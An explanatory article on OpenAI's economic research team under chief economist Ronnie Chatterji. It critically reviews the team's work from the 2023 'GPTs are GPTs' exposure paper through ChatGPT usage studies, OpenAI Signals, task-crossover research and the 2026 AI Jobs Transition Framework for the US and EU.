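# OpenAI's economic research team under chief economist Ronnie Chatterji

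## How OpenAI came to employ economists, 2023 to mid-2025

OpenAI Economic Research, a team at the company that makes ChatGPT, studies how AI affects workers, firms and the wider economy. Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who became OpenAI's first chief economist in October 2024, leads the team. In a call for research proposals, OpenAI (2026) described the team's method as economic research combined with "privacy-preserving analysis of product and usage data". Most economists have no comparable data, because only OpenAI can see what ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users use it for.

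The team writes academic papers, such as the September 2025 study "How People Use ChatGPT", and shorter reports, such as OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which covers how businesses use the company's most capable models. It also runs OpenAI Signals, a public series of aggregated usage data. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* added figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Outside academics do part of the work. OpenAI lists three professors who join the team part-time as "economists in residence", three visiting doctoral students, and a first group of outside researchers with their own projects.

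OpenAI's economic research began before the company had a chief economist, with a paper from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out.

### "GPTs are GPTs" and the idea of exposure

Three OpenAI researchers, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. The first "GPTs" in the title are generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. The second are general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions like printing or the steam engine that spread everywhere, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To test whether language models were general-purpose technologies, the four researchers estimated how much of American work the models could speed up.

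They took their description of American work from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. One of an online merchant's tasks, for example, is to e-mail confirmations of completed transactions. The edition they used lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, and marks each task as "core" or "supplemental" to the occupation. Nearly all of the team's later work on jobs starts from the same database.

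Each task then got one of three labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a person with ChatGPT could do the task in half the time or less, at the same quality.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** the model alone would not halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it would.

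The authors acknowledged that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could easily understand it. The raters were the authors themselves, contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, and GPT-4, then the company's newest model.

To get from tasks to an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues averaged the labels. E1 counts as 1, E2 as a half and E0 as nothing, and core tasks carry double weight. Here is how that would go for an invented occupation, a property surveyor with four tasks:

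| Task | Status | Weight | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect buildings on site | core | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Write survey reports | core | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Answer routine letters | supplemental | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Find comparable sales in the firm's records | supplemental | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |

The weighted values add up to 0 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. Dividing by the total weight of 6 gives an exposure of about 58%. This falls to 50% if E2 counts as zero, which assumes nobody builds the extra software, and rises to 67% if E2 counts as 1.

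On the middle version of the score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Both numbers depend heavily on the E2 label, because most of the exposure came from products that did not exist yet. Based on the human raters' labels, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was only 3% with the language model alone, but 49% with all the plausible software counted in full. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* has a similar range, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%.

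Earlier automation researchers had worried most about routine work, but in this study exposure rose with pay. About a third of workers in jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed, compared with none of the workers in jobs needing the least preparation, such as dishwashing. Occupations that relied on writing and programming tended to be more exposed, while those that relied on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. The result for science and critical thinking reflects the models of early 2023 and has not held up well.

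Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast job losses. Their definition of exposure doesn't distinguish between a tool that helps a worker and one that replaces her, and they didn't predict when anyone would adopt the technology. In the surveyor's case, somebody still has to walk round the building. The firm may hire if cheaper reports bring in more clients, or it may need fewer surveyors if they don't, but the score is 58% in both cases. The score also doesn't measure hours, because a task that takes all morning counts the same as one that takes ten minutes, except that core tasks count double.

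The authors openly acknowledge deeper doubts about the paper's method. The raters knew language models well but were judging occupations they had never worked in. The method also ignored how much each task matters to a job, which produced odd results such as fairly high exposure for barbers. The authors conceded that if jobs do not really break down into lists of tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". OpenAI has since kept to the paper's main caution, and its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) explicitly declines to treat exposure as a forecast of displacement.

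GPT-4's role in the rating turned out to matter as much as the results. It served as an automated classifier, a language model instructed to sort text into fixed categories. In 2023 it sorted task descriptions, which made the work faster. Classifying people's private messages this way also means that no researcher has to read them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which Chatterji co-wrote, used an automated pipeline of this general kind to study how people work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

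The 2023 paper gives some idea of how far to trust such sorting. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time, but both marked roughly 15% of tasks as exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the humans' was only 0.22. On the broader question of whether a task had any exposure, future software included, they agreed 82.1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.65. So a classifier can be serviceable for broad categories but unreliable for fine ones. Its totals can also change with the instructions. A slightly different prompt lowered GPT-4's average score for an occupation by about a fifth, from 0.33 to 0.26, while the human average was 0.29.

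### From AGI Readiness to a chief economist

Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research group before Chatterji arrived. The group belonged to AGI Readiness, a team under the policy researcher Miles Brundage. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Brundage's job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for it, and he concluded that neither was.

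In October 2024 OpenAI broke up the team. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage announced that he was leaving after six years, that the economists would move under Chatterji, and that the rest of his staff would move to other teams. Among his reasons was that OpenAI's prominence made it hard for him to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits on publication reasonable, but wrote that "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. Given the money at stake, he wrote, people "are right to question policy ideas coming from industry".

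Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that losing the economists may have finally pushed Brundage to leave, after OpenAI had given other parts of his policy work to newly hired political veterans. Meyer was guessing, as Brundage's post does not mention the loss and he had not answered Meyer's request for comment. Still, Brundage's general point about research inside a company applies directly to the economists, who were staying where he had decided he could no longer do his own work.

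OpenAI had announced Chatterji's appointment on October 22, the day before Brundage's post. He held a chair in business and public policy at Duke and had recently worked in the Biden administration, first as chief economist of the Department of Commerce and then as White House coordinator for the CHIPS and Science Act, a $52 billion programme to build up American semiconductor manufacturing. He kept the Duke post, and Duke University's profile of him lists both jobs.

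OpenAI (2024) announced that Chatterji would lead research into how AI will influence growth and job creation, including longer-term labor market trends, the worldwide economic effects of building AI infrastructure, and ways to help workers benefit from the technology. The infrastructure topic fits his background, as he had just overseen a national programme of chip factories. OpenAI also had two aims that a university department would not have. It hoped the research would inform policymakers, and it expected the same efforts to help it "better serve OpenAI's developer community" and help businesses grow. The job therefore combined studying what AI does to the economy with making the most of it, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement what should happen if the two conflicted.

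### The July 2025 productivity note

On July 22, 2025, the team published its first look at productivity under Chatterji, a twelve-page note called *Unlocking Economic Opportunity*. It came six months after OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals. Much of the note described usage. Learning accounted for 20% of use, writing and communication for 18%, and programming, data science and mathematics for 7%, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact*. The note's boldest productivity claim was that o1, one of OpenAI's models, raised lawyers' output by between 34% and 140%. That range covers six workflows and doesn't show how much of a lawyer's week they make up.

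OpenAI (2025) led its announcement of the note with time savings, writing that ChatGPT "has saved teachers nearly six hours per week" and had saved Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day on rote tasks.

The claim about teachers goes further than its source. In a separate announcement about a training academy for teachers, OpenAI (2025) attributed the six hours to a Gallup survey and accurately said that educators who used "an AI tool" reported the saving. Gecker (2025), in *Teachers who used AI tools to help with grading and lessons*, also reported it as what teachers say about AI tools. The number is therefore teachers' own estimate, covers all AI products, and applies only to teachers who had chosen to use one. In the productivity announcement, however, OpenAI credited ChatGPT with the saving. The Pennsylvania figure is about ChatGPT, since it comes from a pilot in which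 the state gave the product to some of its employees, but it is also self-reported.

A third statistic changed between the two documents. The note, *Unlocking Economic Opportunity* (OpenAI, 2025), puts the share of employed US adults who use ChatGPT at work at 28%. In the announcement, the 28% is a share of only those employed adults who have ever used ChatGPT. If half of employed adults had ever used it, that would be 14% of all employed adults.

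If Pennsylvania's self-reported time savings were accurate and held every day, a worker would finish an eight-hour day's work, 480 minutes, in 385, and output per hour would rise by about 25%. The note puts US productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, so a 25% gain across many workplaces would be hard to miss.

Reported time savings may not translate into equal gains in output, for several reasons. Respondents have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool. They are also users, who presumably include the people the tool helps most. A faster draft may need more checking, by the same worker or by a colleague whose time the survey does not count. And saved minutes raise output only if the worker does something productive with them. A teacher who uses them to get home earlier is better off but does not teach more.

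Later evidence on the wider economy fits this pattern of large gains on tasks and small or uncertain gains overall. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that gains on individual tasks "do not automatically translate into measurable productivity or wage effects". The Economic Innovation Group compared AI adoption with productivity growth by sector and got mixed results. Brookings (2026) reported that higher adoption in the United States than in Europe is associated with a small productivity advantage across industries, which is encouraging for OpenAI's case but is only a correlation. Chatterji argued in an interview with iCapital that traditional measures may be missing much of AI's impact. He may well be right, but that would be a reason to build better measures, and users' estimates are a weak substitute in the meantime.

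OpenAI has continued to use people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. It surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reported that December. A year later, the team studied more than 1,800 scientists, who estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). These surveys are good evidence that people find the tools useful, but as measurements of productivity they have the same weakness as the July 2025 figures.

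Alongside the note, OpenAI announced a twelve-month collaboration that might have addressed the problem. Chatterji began working with Jason Furman of Harvard, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. Furman and Strain together gave the project credibility with both parties. The three were to develop a research agenda and metrics for AI's effect on jobs and productivity, working from a new OpenAI office in Washington called the Workshop.

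The twelve months ended in July 2026, apparently without a published joint paper, agenda or set of metrics. Strain wrote about the team's work as a commentator in National Review in September 2025, and called the study of ChatGPT use "timely and important". OpenAI does not currently list him or Furman among its economic research collaborators.

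## The 2025 study of ChatGPT use and the usage data published since

Two months after the July 2025 note, which included self-reported time savings, the team published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The study sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by purpose, subject and type of request. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and two of them, Tom Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig, have since left. The seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the study as working paper 34255.

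Chatterji and colleagues reported that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. These users were about 10% of the world's adults, so even a use that made up a tiny share of messages could involve millions of people.

### Sorting messages without reading them

The main sample was a random selection of messages that people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School group with which Deming is associated, put the sample at about 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million.

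Software first removed personal details from the messages. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, then labelled each message by whether it was for work, what it was about, what kind of response the user wanted, how satisfied the user seemed, and which O\*NET work activity it matched.

GitHub user cipherself collected the classifier's short instructions from the paper in *OpenAI classifier prompts*. Under the work prompt, the classifier judges whether the user's last message seems likely to be related to "doing some work/employment". The prompt's examples are "Rewrite this HR complaint", which counts as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?", which does not. In his newsletter, Forklightning, Deming explained that the classifier also received the ten previous messages, but no information about the user's job or education. If a nurse asked about ice and pimples on behalf of a patient, the classifier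 would therefore probably count the message as personal use. Mistakes like this distort the measured level of work use more than the trend, provided the classifier makes them at a steady rate.

To check the labels without opening private messages, the researchers compared the classifiers with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, pointed out that WildChat's users had chosen a non-standard interface and tended to be technical. A classifier that agrees with humans about these users' messages may do worse on messages from teenagers or pensioners. As with GPT-4's ratings in 2023, the finer results, such as the matches to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate" work activities, deserve less trust than the broad ones.

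To connect messages with users' jobs and schooling, the team used a data clean room, a closed computing environment that lets researchers see combined results but not individual records. It reported nothing for groups of fewer than 100 users, which left gaps in its tables for some occupations. Work accounted for 57% of messages from users in computer-related occupations, compared with only 40% from those in non-professional ones.

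### Work use grew while its share fell

The study's best-known finding is that most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with work. eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) gives the paper's counts, in millions of messages a day:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 (47%) | 716 (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Non-work | 238 (53%) | 1,911 (73%) | 8.0 times |
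| Total | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 times |

The number of work messages people sent ChatGPT each day more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, rising by 503 million. Total daily messages rose by 2,176 million, so work accounted for only 23% of the growth, and its share of all messages fell by 20 percentage points.

Deming reported that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, so new users with less interest in work can't explain most of the shift. People found more personal uses the longer they stayed. Some may also have moved their work to business accounts paid for by their employers, which the study excluded.

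Chatterji and colleagues concluded that economists had given too little attention to home production, the useful things people do for themselves without pay, like helping a child with algebra. They judged AI's impact there to be similar in scale to its impact on paid work, and possibly larger. That is plausible, but a count of messages can't establish it, because one message that fixes a company's pricing model may be worth more than a thousand about dinner.

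### What people asked about, and who they were

Three subjects made up nearly 80% of messages: Practical Guidance (28.3%), which includes tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans, Writing (28.1%) and Seeking Information (21.3%). Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for about one message in ten. Writing was the most common subject at work, with about 40% of messages. In roughly two thirds of all writing requests, the user supplied text for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change.

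Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, which surprised Deming. Coding makes up a much larger share in Anthropic's data on its Claude models, the nearest comparison. Programmers may prefer Claude, but the two companies also count differently. Deming noted that Anthropic classified only messages that matched a job task, whereas his team classified all messages, including those about recipes.

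Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. A widely read article in *Harvard Business Review* had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums. People presumably post about unusual uses more readily than about routine ones such as rewording an e-mail, and the message data are much better evidence on this point.

The authors inferred gender from first names. Among users with typically masculine or feminine names, about 80% of early adopters had masculine names, but by June 2025, 52% of active users had feminine ones. The method excludes people with gender-neutral names and misclassifies some others. These errors are unlikely to explain such a large change by themselves, but the method is too imprecise to establish that women had become the majority.

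ChatGPT use remained highest in rich countries, but between May 2024 and May 2025 it grew fastest in countries where annual GDP per person was between $10,000 and $40,000. That range is mostly middle-income and excludes the world's poorest countries, though OpenAI and others usually describe this as growth in lower-income countries.

### The claim about decision support

The authors' broadest conclusion was that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support". They reached it by sorting messages in a new way, according to what the user wants. In an Asking message, the user seeks information or clarification, such as the difference between correlation and causation, to inform a decision. In a Doing message, the user wants a finished product, such as a more formal version of an e-mail. In an Expressing message, the user states a view or feeling and requests nothing.

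| | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Work messages | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Some of the data support the claim. Asking grew faster than Doing over the year, and both a classifier and user feedback suggested that users were happier with the answers to Asking messages. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was one of the top two work activities in every occupation group with enough data for a ranking. It came first in sales, where Deming had expected selling instead.

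But at work, where economic value is easiest to look for, Doing leads Asking by 21 points. Requests to produce or change a piece of writing make up about 35% of work messages, as many as all Asking messages. Part of the conclusion is also built into the definition of Asking, which treats the information as serving a decision. About 90% of Seeking Information messages count as Asking, even though they include requests for simple facts about people and places, such as an actor's age, that involve no decision.

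The researchers had data on messages, but not on the decisions that followed or on what users would have done without ChatGPT. A confident wrong answer might please the user and make the decision worse. The data do support the narrower claim that people want advice from ChatGPT about as often as they want finished work. This matters for research on jobs because exposure scores represent a job as a list of tasks, and general advice is hard to assign to any one of them.

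### An outside check

OpenAI publishes only summary statistics, so nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead used a crowdsourcing site to pay 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The histories contained 202,590 conversations and ran to February 2026. They then applied OpenAI's published prompts to the conversations, using a smaller OpenAI model.

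The main categories produced similar results on data that OpenAI had not selected. Practical Guidance was the largest, at 28.8%, and personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth. The donors were online gig workers and students, and two thirds of them were men, so these figures are not national averages.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that OpenAI's categories hide a good deal of detail. When they used software to group the conversations without a fixed list, health was the largest cluster in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. OpenAI's Practical Guidance category includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice.

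Expressing had grown to about a fifth of conversations in each country. Between each person's first three active months and their last three, it rose by 13.7 percentage points while Asking fell by 10.6. Their definition of Expressing differs somewhat from OpenAI's, so the levels are not strictly comparable. One of the two authors read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all contained a request. One Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. Deming had written that Expressing messages "have little or no economic content". A classifier that labels each message separately may put the user's account of the purchase under Expressing and the question under Asking, though neither makes much sense alone.

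### OpenAI Signals

In 2026 the team turned its one-off study into a regular series. OpenAI announced Signals that February in *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), to help policymakers and researchers measure an economy that was changing faster than official statistics could follow. It added data for individual countries in August. In October, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) added the breakdown by 165 work activities, about half of those the 2025 study used. Anyone may reuse the data with attribution. An education economist could now compare how often people in different countries use ChatGPT to prepare teaching materials, and set that against school statistics, but would still have to accept OpenAI's labels because the messages stay private.

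The numbers in OpenAI's August release, *From asking to doing* (2026), need to be read separately from the commentary. The title and opening describe a shift over time, but the main statistic behind them compares two settings. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. The 2025 study had already found a similar difference, and the share of Doing in the donated conversations did not grow. Other findings in the release are more solid. Making and analysing images and other media reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, and people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country.

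A shift towards Doing may well be happening in places these data don't cover. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and includes only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Leaving out Codex matters more as its use grows. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI itself. Looking back in 2026 on the usage studies, including his own, Deming remarked that chatbots "may already be yesterday's technology".

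The team tracks companies in a separate series. According to *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June 2026, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. OpenAI also compares "frontier" firms, the top 10% by tokens per active user, with "typical" firms, the middle 10%. Frontier firms' usage per person was 2.6 times that of typical firms in January and 8.3 times in June. This gap between companies is related to what OpenAI calls the capability overhang, the difference between what its models can do and what people use them for.

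OpenAI says the leading firms "are pulling away", but it ranks the firms afresh every month, so the June leaders may not be the January leaders. Agents also use far more tokens than chat does, so a few firms that adopted Codex heavily could widen the gap without getting proportionately more done. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value. Between February and June, the number of weekly Codex users rose 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering, but OpenAI gives no starting numbers, and growth rates can easily be high when a department starts with hardly any users.

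### Task crossover

In July 2026 the team used its message data to ask whether AI is changing who does what at work. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) studied "task crossover", in which a worker uses AI for a task that historically belonged to another occupation. One of their examples is a salesperson who analyses a customer dataset instead of sending it to an analyst.

The researchers took more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight occupational groups: marketing, sales, engineering, design, law, finance, customer experience and human resources. A model matched each message to one detailed O\*NET activity, and the researchers compared that activity with the ones O\*NET lists for the sender's occupation. Activities close in meaning to a listed one counted as the sender's own. Activities common to most of the groups, like writing e-mails, counted as generic.

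The result was that 61.5% of messages were generic, 21.8% fell within the user's occupation and 16.8% belonged to another. The headline figure leaves out the generic messages:

16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8) = 16.8 ÷ 38.6 = 43.5%

Both numbers are correct, but they are shares of different totals. About one in six of all work messages concerns work outside the user's own occupation. The larger figure, which Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) rounded to 44%, is a share of only the two fifths of messages that are specific to any occupation.

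The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as another occupation's work. On the narrower base, crossover reached 77% in customer experience, 75% in design and 69% in human resources. AI may have transformed these jobs, or O\*NET's lists may describe them badly. One recurring crossover task is discussing goods or services with customers, which counts as customer-experience work even though marketers did it long before ChatGPT. Another is calculating financial data, which was most prominent among salespeople, who also worked out prices long before ChatGPT.

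Chin and Richmond acknowledge that their main limitation is that they cannot tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI. They also did not see whether anyone used the output or whether a specialist checked it. People tend to seek help with unfamiliar tasks, so crossover could be more common in their messages than in their work overall.

The sample is also narrow. It includes only ChatGPT users in the United States, and no teachers, nurses or builders. The researchers learned people's occupations from ChatGPT Business, a workplace plan, but took the messages from their individual accounts. If workers use the company account for their core tasks and their own account for other tasks, the study overstates crossover. The researchers also dropped messages about occupations outside the eight, such as healthcare, which lowers the study's estimate of crossover.

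Crossover was somewhat more common in small workplaces. Among people with typical message volumes, it made up 18.9% of messages in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. This fits the idea that people turn to AI when they have no specialist colleague to ask, although heavy users showed no such pattern.

A follow-up in September examined whether workers kept doing the new tasks. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) raised the possibility that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported in *OpenAI最新研究* (2026) that the researchers analysed more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026 and followed about 6,200 workers through those months. It also reported that crossover tasks a worker had already tried rose from 13.1% of their AI-assisted work activity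 in April to 25.9% in July. Some of that rise may come from the measure itself, because more tasks count as already tried the longer researchers follow a worker.

A comparison between workers is more informative. Those who had used AI for a particular crossover task in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. The habit therefore persists for some people, but not for most. It may also persist because the task was always part of the person's job and O\*NET had listed it under another occupation.

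The researchers also looked for signs that AI use spreads between colleagues. Where someone in a workplace already used AI for a given crossover task, 3.1% of their coworkers began doing the same the next month, compared with 2.5% elsewhere. Colleagues share an employer and often a project, which could explain such a small gap even if they didn't influence each other.

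## The 2026 reports on which jobs AI may change

ChatGPT messages show which tasks people use AI for, but not whether employers will need more or fewer workers. In April 2026 the team published the AI Jobs Transition Framework, a method for approaching that question. Its author, Alex Martin Richmond, has a doctorate in economics from MIT and co-wrote the task crossover study. She presented the framework in a 2026 talk at the World Bank.

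Richmond (2026) pointed out in *The AI jobs transition framework* that two occupations can have similar 2023 exposure scores but very different prospects. Court reporters rank in the top five on some measures of exposure, yet most jurisdictions legally require a person to certify each transcript. She therefore combined exposure with two other properties of an occupation.

- **Human necessity** means that a job still needs a person, for one of three reasons. The work may be physical, like a plumber's. The law may require a licensed or accountable person, such as a judge. Or the service may depend on a relationship, as teaching does. A customer's preference for talking to a human is not enough, so customer service representatives don't qualify.
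- **Demand elasticity** is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price cut leads people to buy 15% more, the elasticity is -1.5. Demand is called elastic when the number is beyond -1.

Richmond sorted 921 US occupations in three steps. If AI can do little of the work, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change. If AI can do a lot of it, and lower prices would raise demand enough to make up for the labor saved, the occupation goes into the growing group. The remaining occupations are those where AI would probably reduce the number of workers needed. They count as reorganizing if the work still requires a person, and as being at higher automation risk if it doesn't. In its announcement, OpenAI gave examples of each:

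| Group | Share of US jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Reorganizing | 24% | lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Growing | 12% | tutors, mental-health counselors, financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | electricians, roofers, many food-service workers |

Richmond expects that employment may fall in the "reorganizing" group, despite its mild name. That group and the higher-risk group together make up 42% of US jobs, all in occupations where AI may reduce the need for workers. She stresses that these shares are not forecasts of job losses.

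### Why elasticity matters so much

A simplified example, which is not Richmond's own formula, shows how demand can decide whether an occupation grows or shrinks. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of output by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%.

| Elasticity | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| -1.5 | up 15% | 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, up 3.5% |
| -0.3 | up 3% | 0.9 × 1.03 = 0.927, down 7.3% |

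Employment does not change at an elasticity of about -1.1. The result also depends on how much of their savings firms pass on to customers. If they pass on only half, the price falls by 5%, and employment drops by about 3% even with an elasticity of -1.5.

Very little of this comes from market data. Richmond got the elasticities from OpenAI's own language models. For each occupation, she gave a model the O\*NET description and asked how much more of the occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. She identifies the model as GPT-5.4 in the main text but as the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in an appendix. She also used GPT-5.4 to assign the human necessity labels, though the methodology appendix attributes them to "structured rules" that she doesn't list.

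Richmond calls the elasticities the least directly observed part of the framework. She compares a few with published research and describes the results as largely consistent. But the published estimate she cites for teachers in Wisconsin is -0.72, while the model's estimates for teachers run from -0.3 to -0.45. An error of that size matters because, in the simplified example, employment falls 3.5% with an elasticity of -0.72 and 7.3% with one of -0.3. She also names home health aides among the least elastic occupations, although their estimated elasticity of -0.8 is further from zero than the teachers'.

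The placement of software developers is also puzzling. Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which would normally suggest growth, but OpenAI gives them as an example of a reorganizing job. Because OpenAI sells coding tools, readers would particularly want to see how it classified this occupation. Richmond promised further details and robustness checks in a technical appendix. In her June report on Europe, she explained the sorting rule more fully but included no robustness checks on the US groups.

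She gives other substantial caveats. The framework treats an occupation as a collection of separate tasks, but automating one task can make the remaining ones more valuable. It also leaves out most effects on wages and on other occupations. And if AI makes some output extremely cheap, people may eventually have all they want of it, and employment may then fall even where demand was once elastic.

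### Checking the groups against ChatGPT use

Richmond presents ChatGPT data as validation of the framework. She compared each group's theoretical exposure with its realized exposure. Theoretical exposure is the share of task time that AI could affect, and realized exposure is the part of that share that also appears in work-related ChatGPT use. The theoretical scores use task labels from "GPTs are GPTs", which predate today's agents. The usage data cover consumer accounts in the second half of 2025.

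Realized exposure measures how ChatGPT use is spread across tasks, rather than how much of the work AI does. Richmond compared each task's share of ChatGPT messages with its share of American working time. Suppose that writing reports takes up 2% of working time. It counts as fully realized if it also makes up 2% of work messages, and as half realized if it makes up 1%. Both results would be the same whether people sent a million messages a day or a billion, so a score of 24% doesn't mean that workers use ChatGPT for 24% of their time. Richmond plans to index later scores to this first one so that they can show growth in use.

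She also had no information about users' occupations. If people often ask ChatGPT to proofread, that raises the score of every occupation whose tasks include proofreading, regardless of who sent the messages.

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Realized ÷ theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Growing | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Reorganizing | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
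| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond concludes that exposure alone is a weak guide to where AI will put pressure on jobs. But the last column varies only between 22% and 31%, so usage largely follows exposure. Realized exposure is also almost the same in growing jobs and those at higher risk, so the data don't distinguish the two groups. The best support for her argument is the comparison between growing and reorganizing jobs. Their theoretical exposure is similar, but realized exposure is about 50% higher in the growing group, as one might expect if the need for a person slows adoption.

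OpenAI reported that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in the highest-risk jobs. Richmond compares these jobs with those facing less immediate pressure, and her scores give a ratio of 3.7. In the announcement, OpenAI instead compared them with "the workforce more broadly". The average of the four scores, weighted by each group's share of jobs, is about 13.5%, so the ratio on that comparison is only about 1.8.

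Richmond also uses the difference between theoretical and realized exposure to measure the capability overhang. The gap is widest in the higher-risk group, at 66 percentage points. Not all of it is wasted potential, because some comes from how the score compares shares, and some comes from tasks where the 2023 raters assumed software that a given employer may not have, or where checking the model's output is more work than doing the job by hand.

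Unemployment figures so far don't support the ordering of the groups. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three exposed groups and by 0.6 points, from 4.5% to 5.1%, in the group with less immediate change. Richmond reports these figures and takes them as a sign that AI is hard to connect to the overall labor market. Her method assigns unemployed people to groups by their most recent job, so it can't assign graduates who have never had a job. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, these figures would miss much of the effect.

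### The European version

In *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, Richmond (2026) applied the method to 2,609 occupations in ESCO, the EU's official classification. OpenAI announced the results on June 29 in *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026).

| | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 14% |
| Reorganizing | 24% | 27% |
| Growing | 12% | 12% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 47% |

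Richmond attributes the differences to the mix of jobs. Europe has relatively more people in manufacturing, skilled trades, care and education, and the United States has more in management, sales and business services that firms can deliver online. This explanation may well be right, but she also changed the method. The US cutoff for high exposure is roughly 15 hours of AI-applicable tasks in a 40-hour week, or 37.5%. The European cutoff is 50% of the work, which she chose because it best preserved the American division between high and low exposure.

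The classification of borderline jobs matters more here. In the US report, Richmond describes the higher-risk group as including jobs with an "ambiguous" demand response and little need for a person. In the EU report, she counts such jobs as reorganizing if the estimated fall in employment is no more than 0.5%. If she applied the US rule as she described it, this change alone would make Europe's higher-risk group smaller and its reorganizing group larger, which is the pattern she found. A difference of three or four points is too small to interpret without knowing how many jobs changed groups because of the rule.

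The results by country vary more. Luxembourg has the highest share of employment in growing occupations, at 22%, while 59% of Romania's employment is in occupations with less immediate change. Germany and Greece have the largest higher-risk shares, at 17%. Richmond emphasizes that institutions such as licensing and public budgets shape what AI does to jobs, but the national figures don't account for how those institutions differ between countries. A bookkeeper gets the same label in Germany as in Romania, and the countries' figures differ only because of how many people work in each broad group of occupations.

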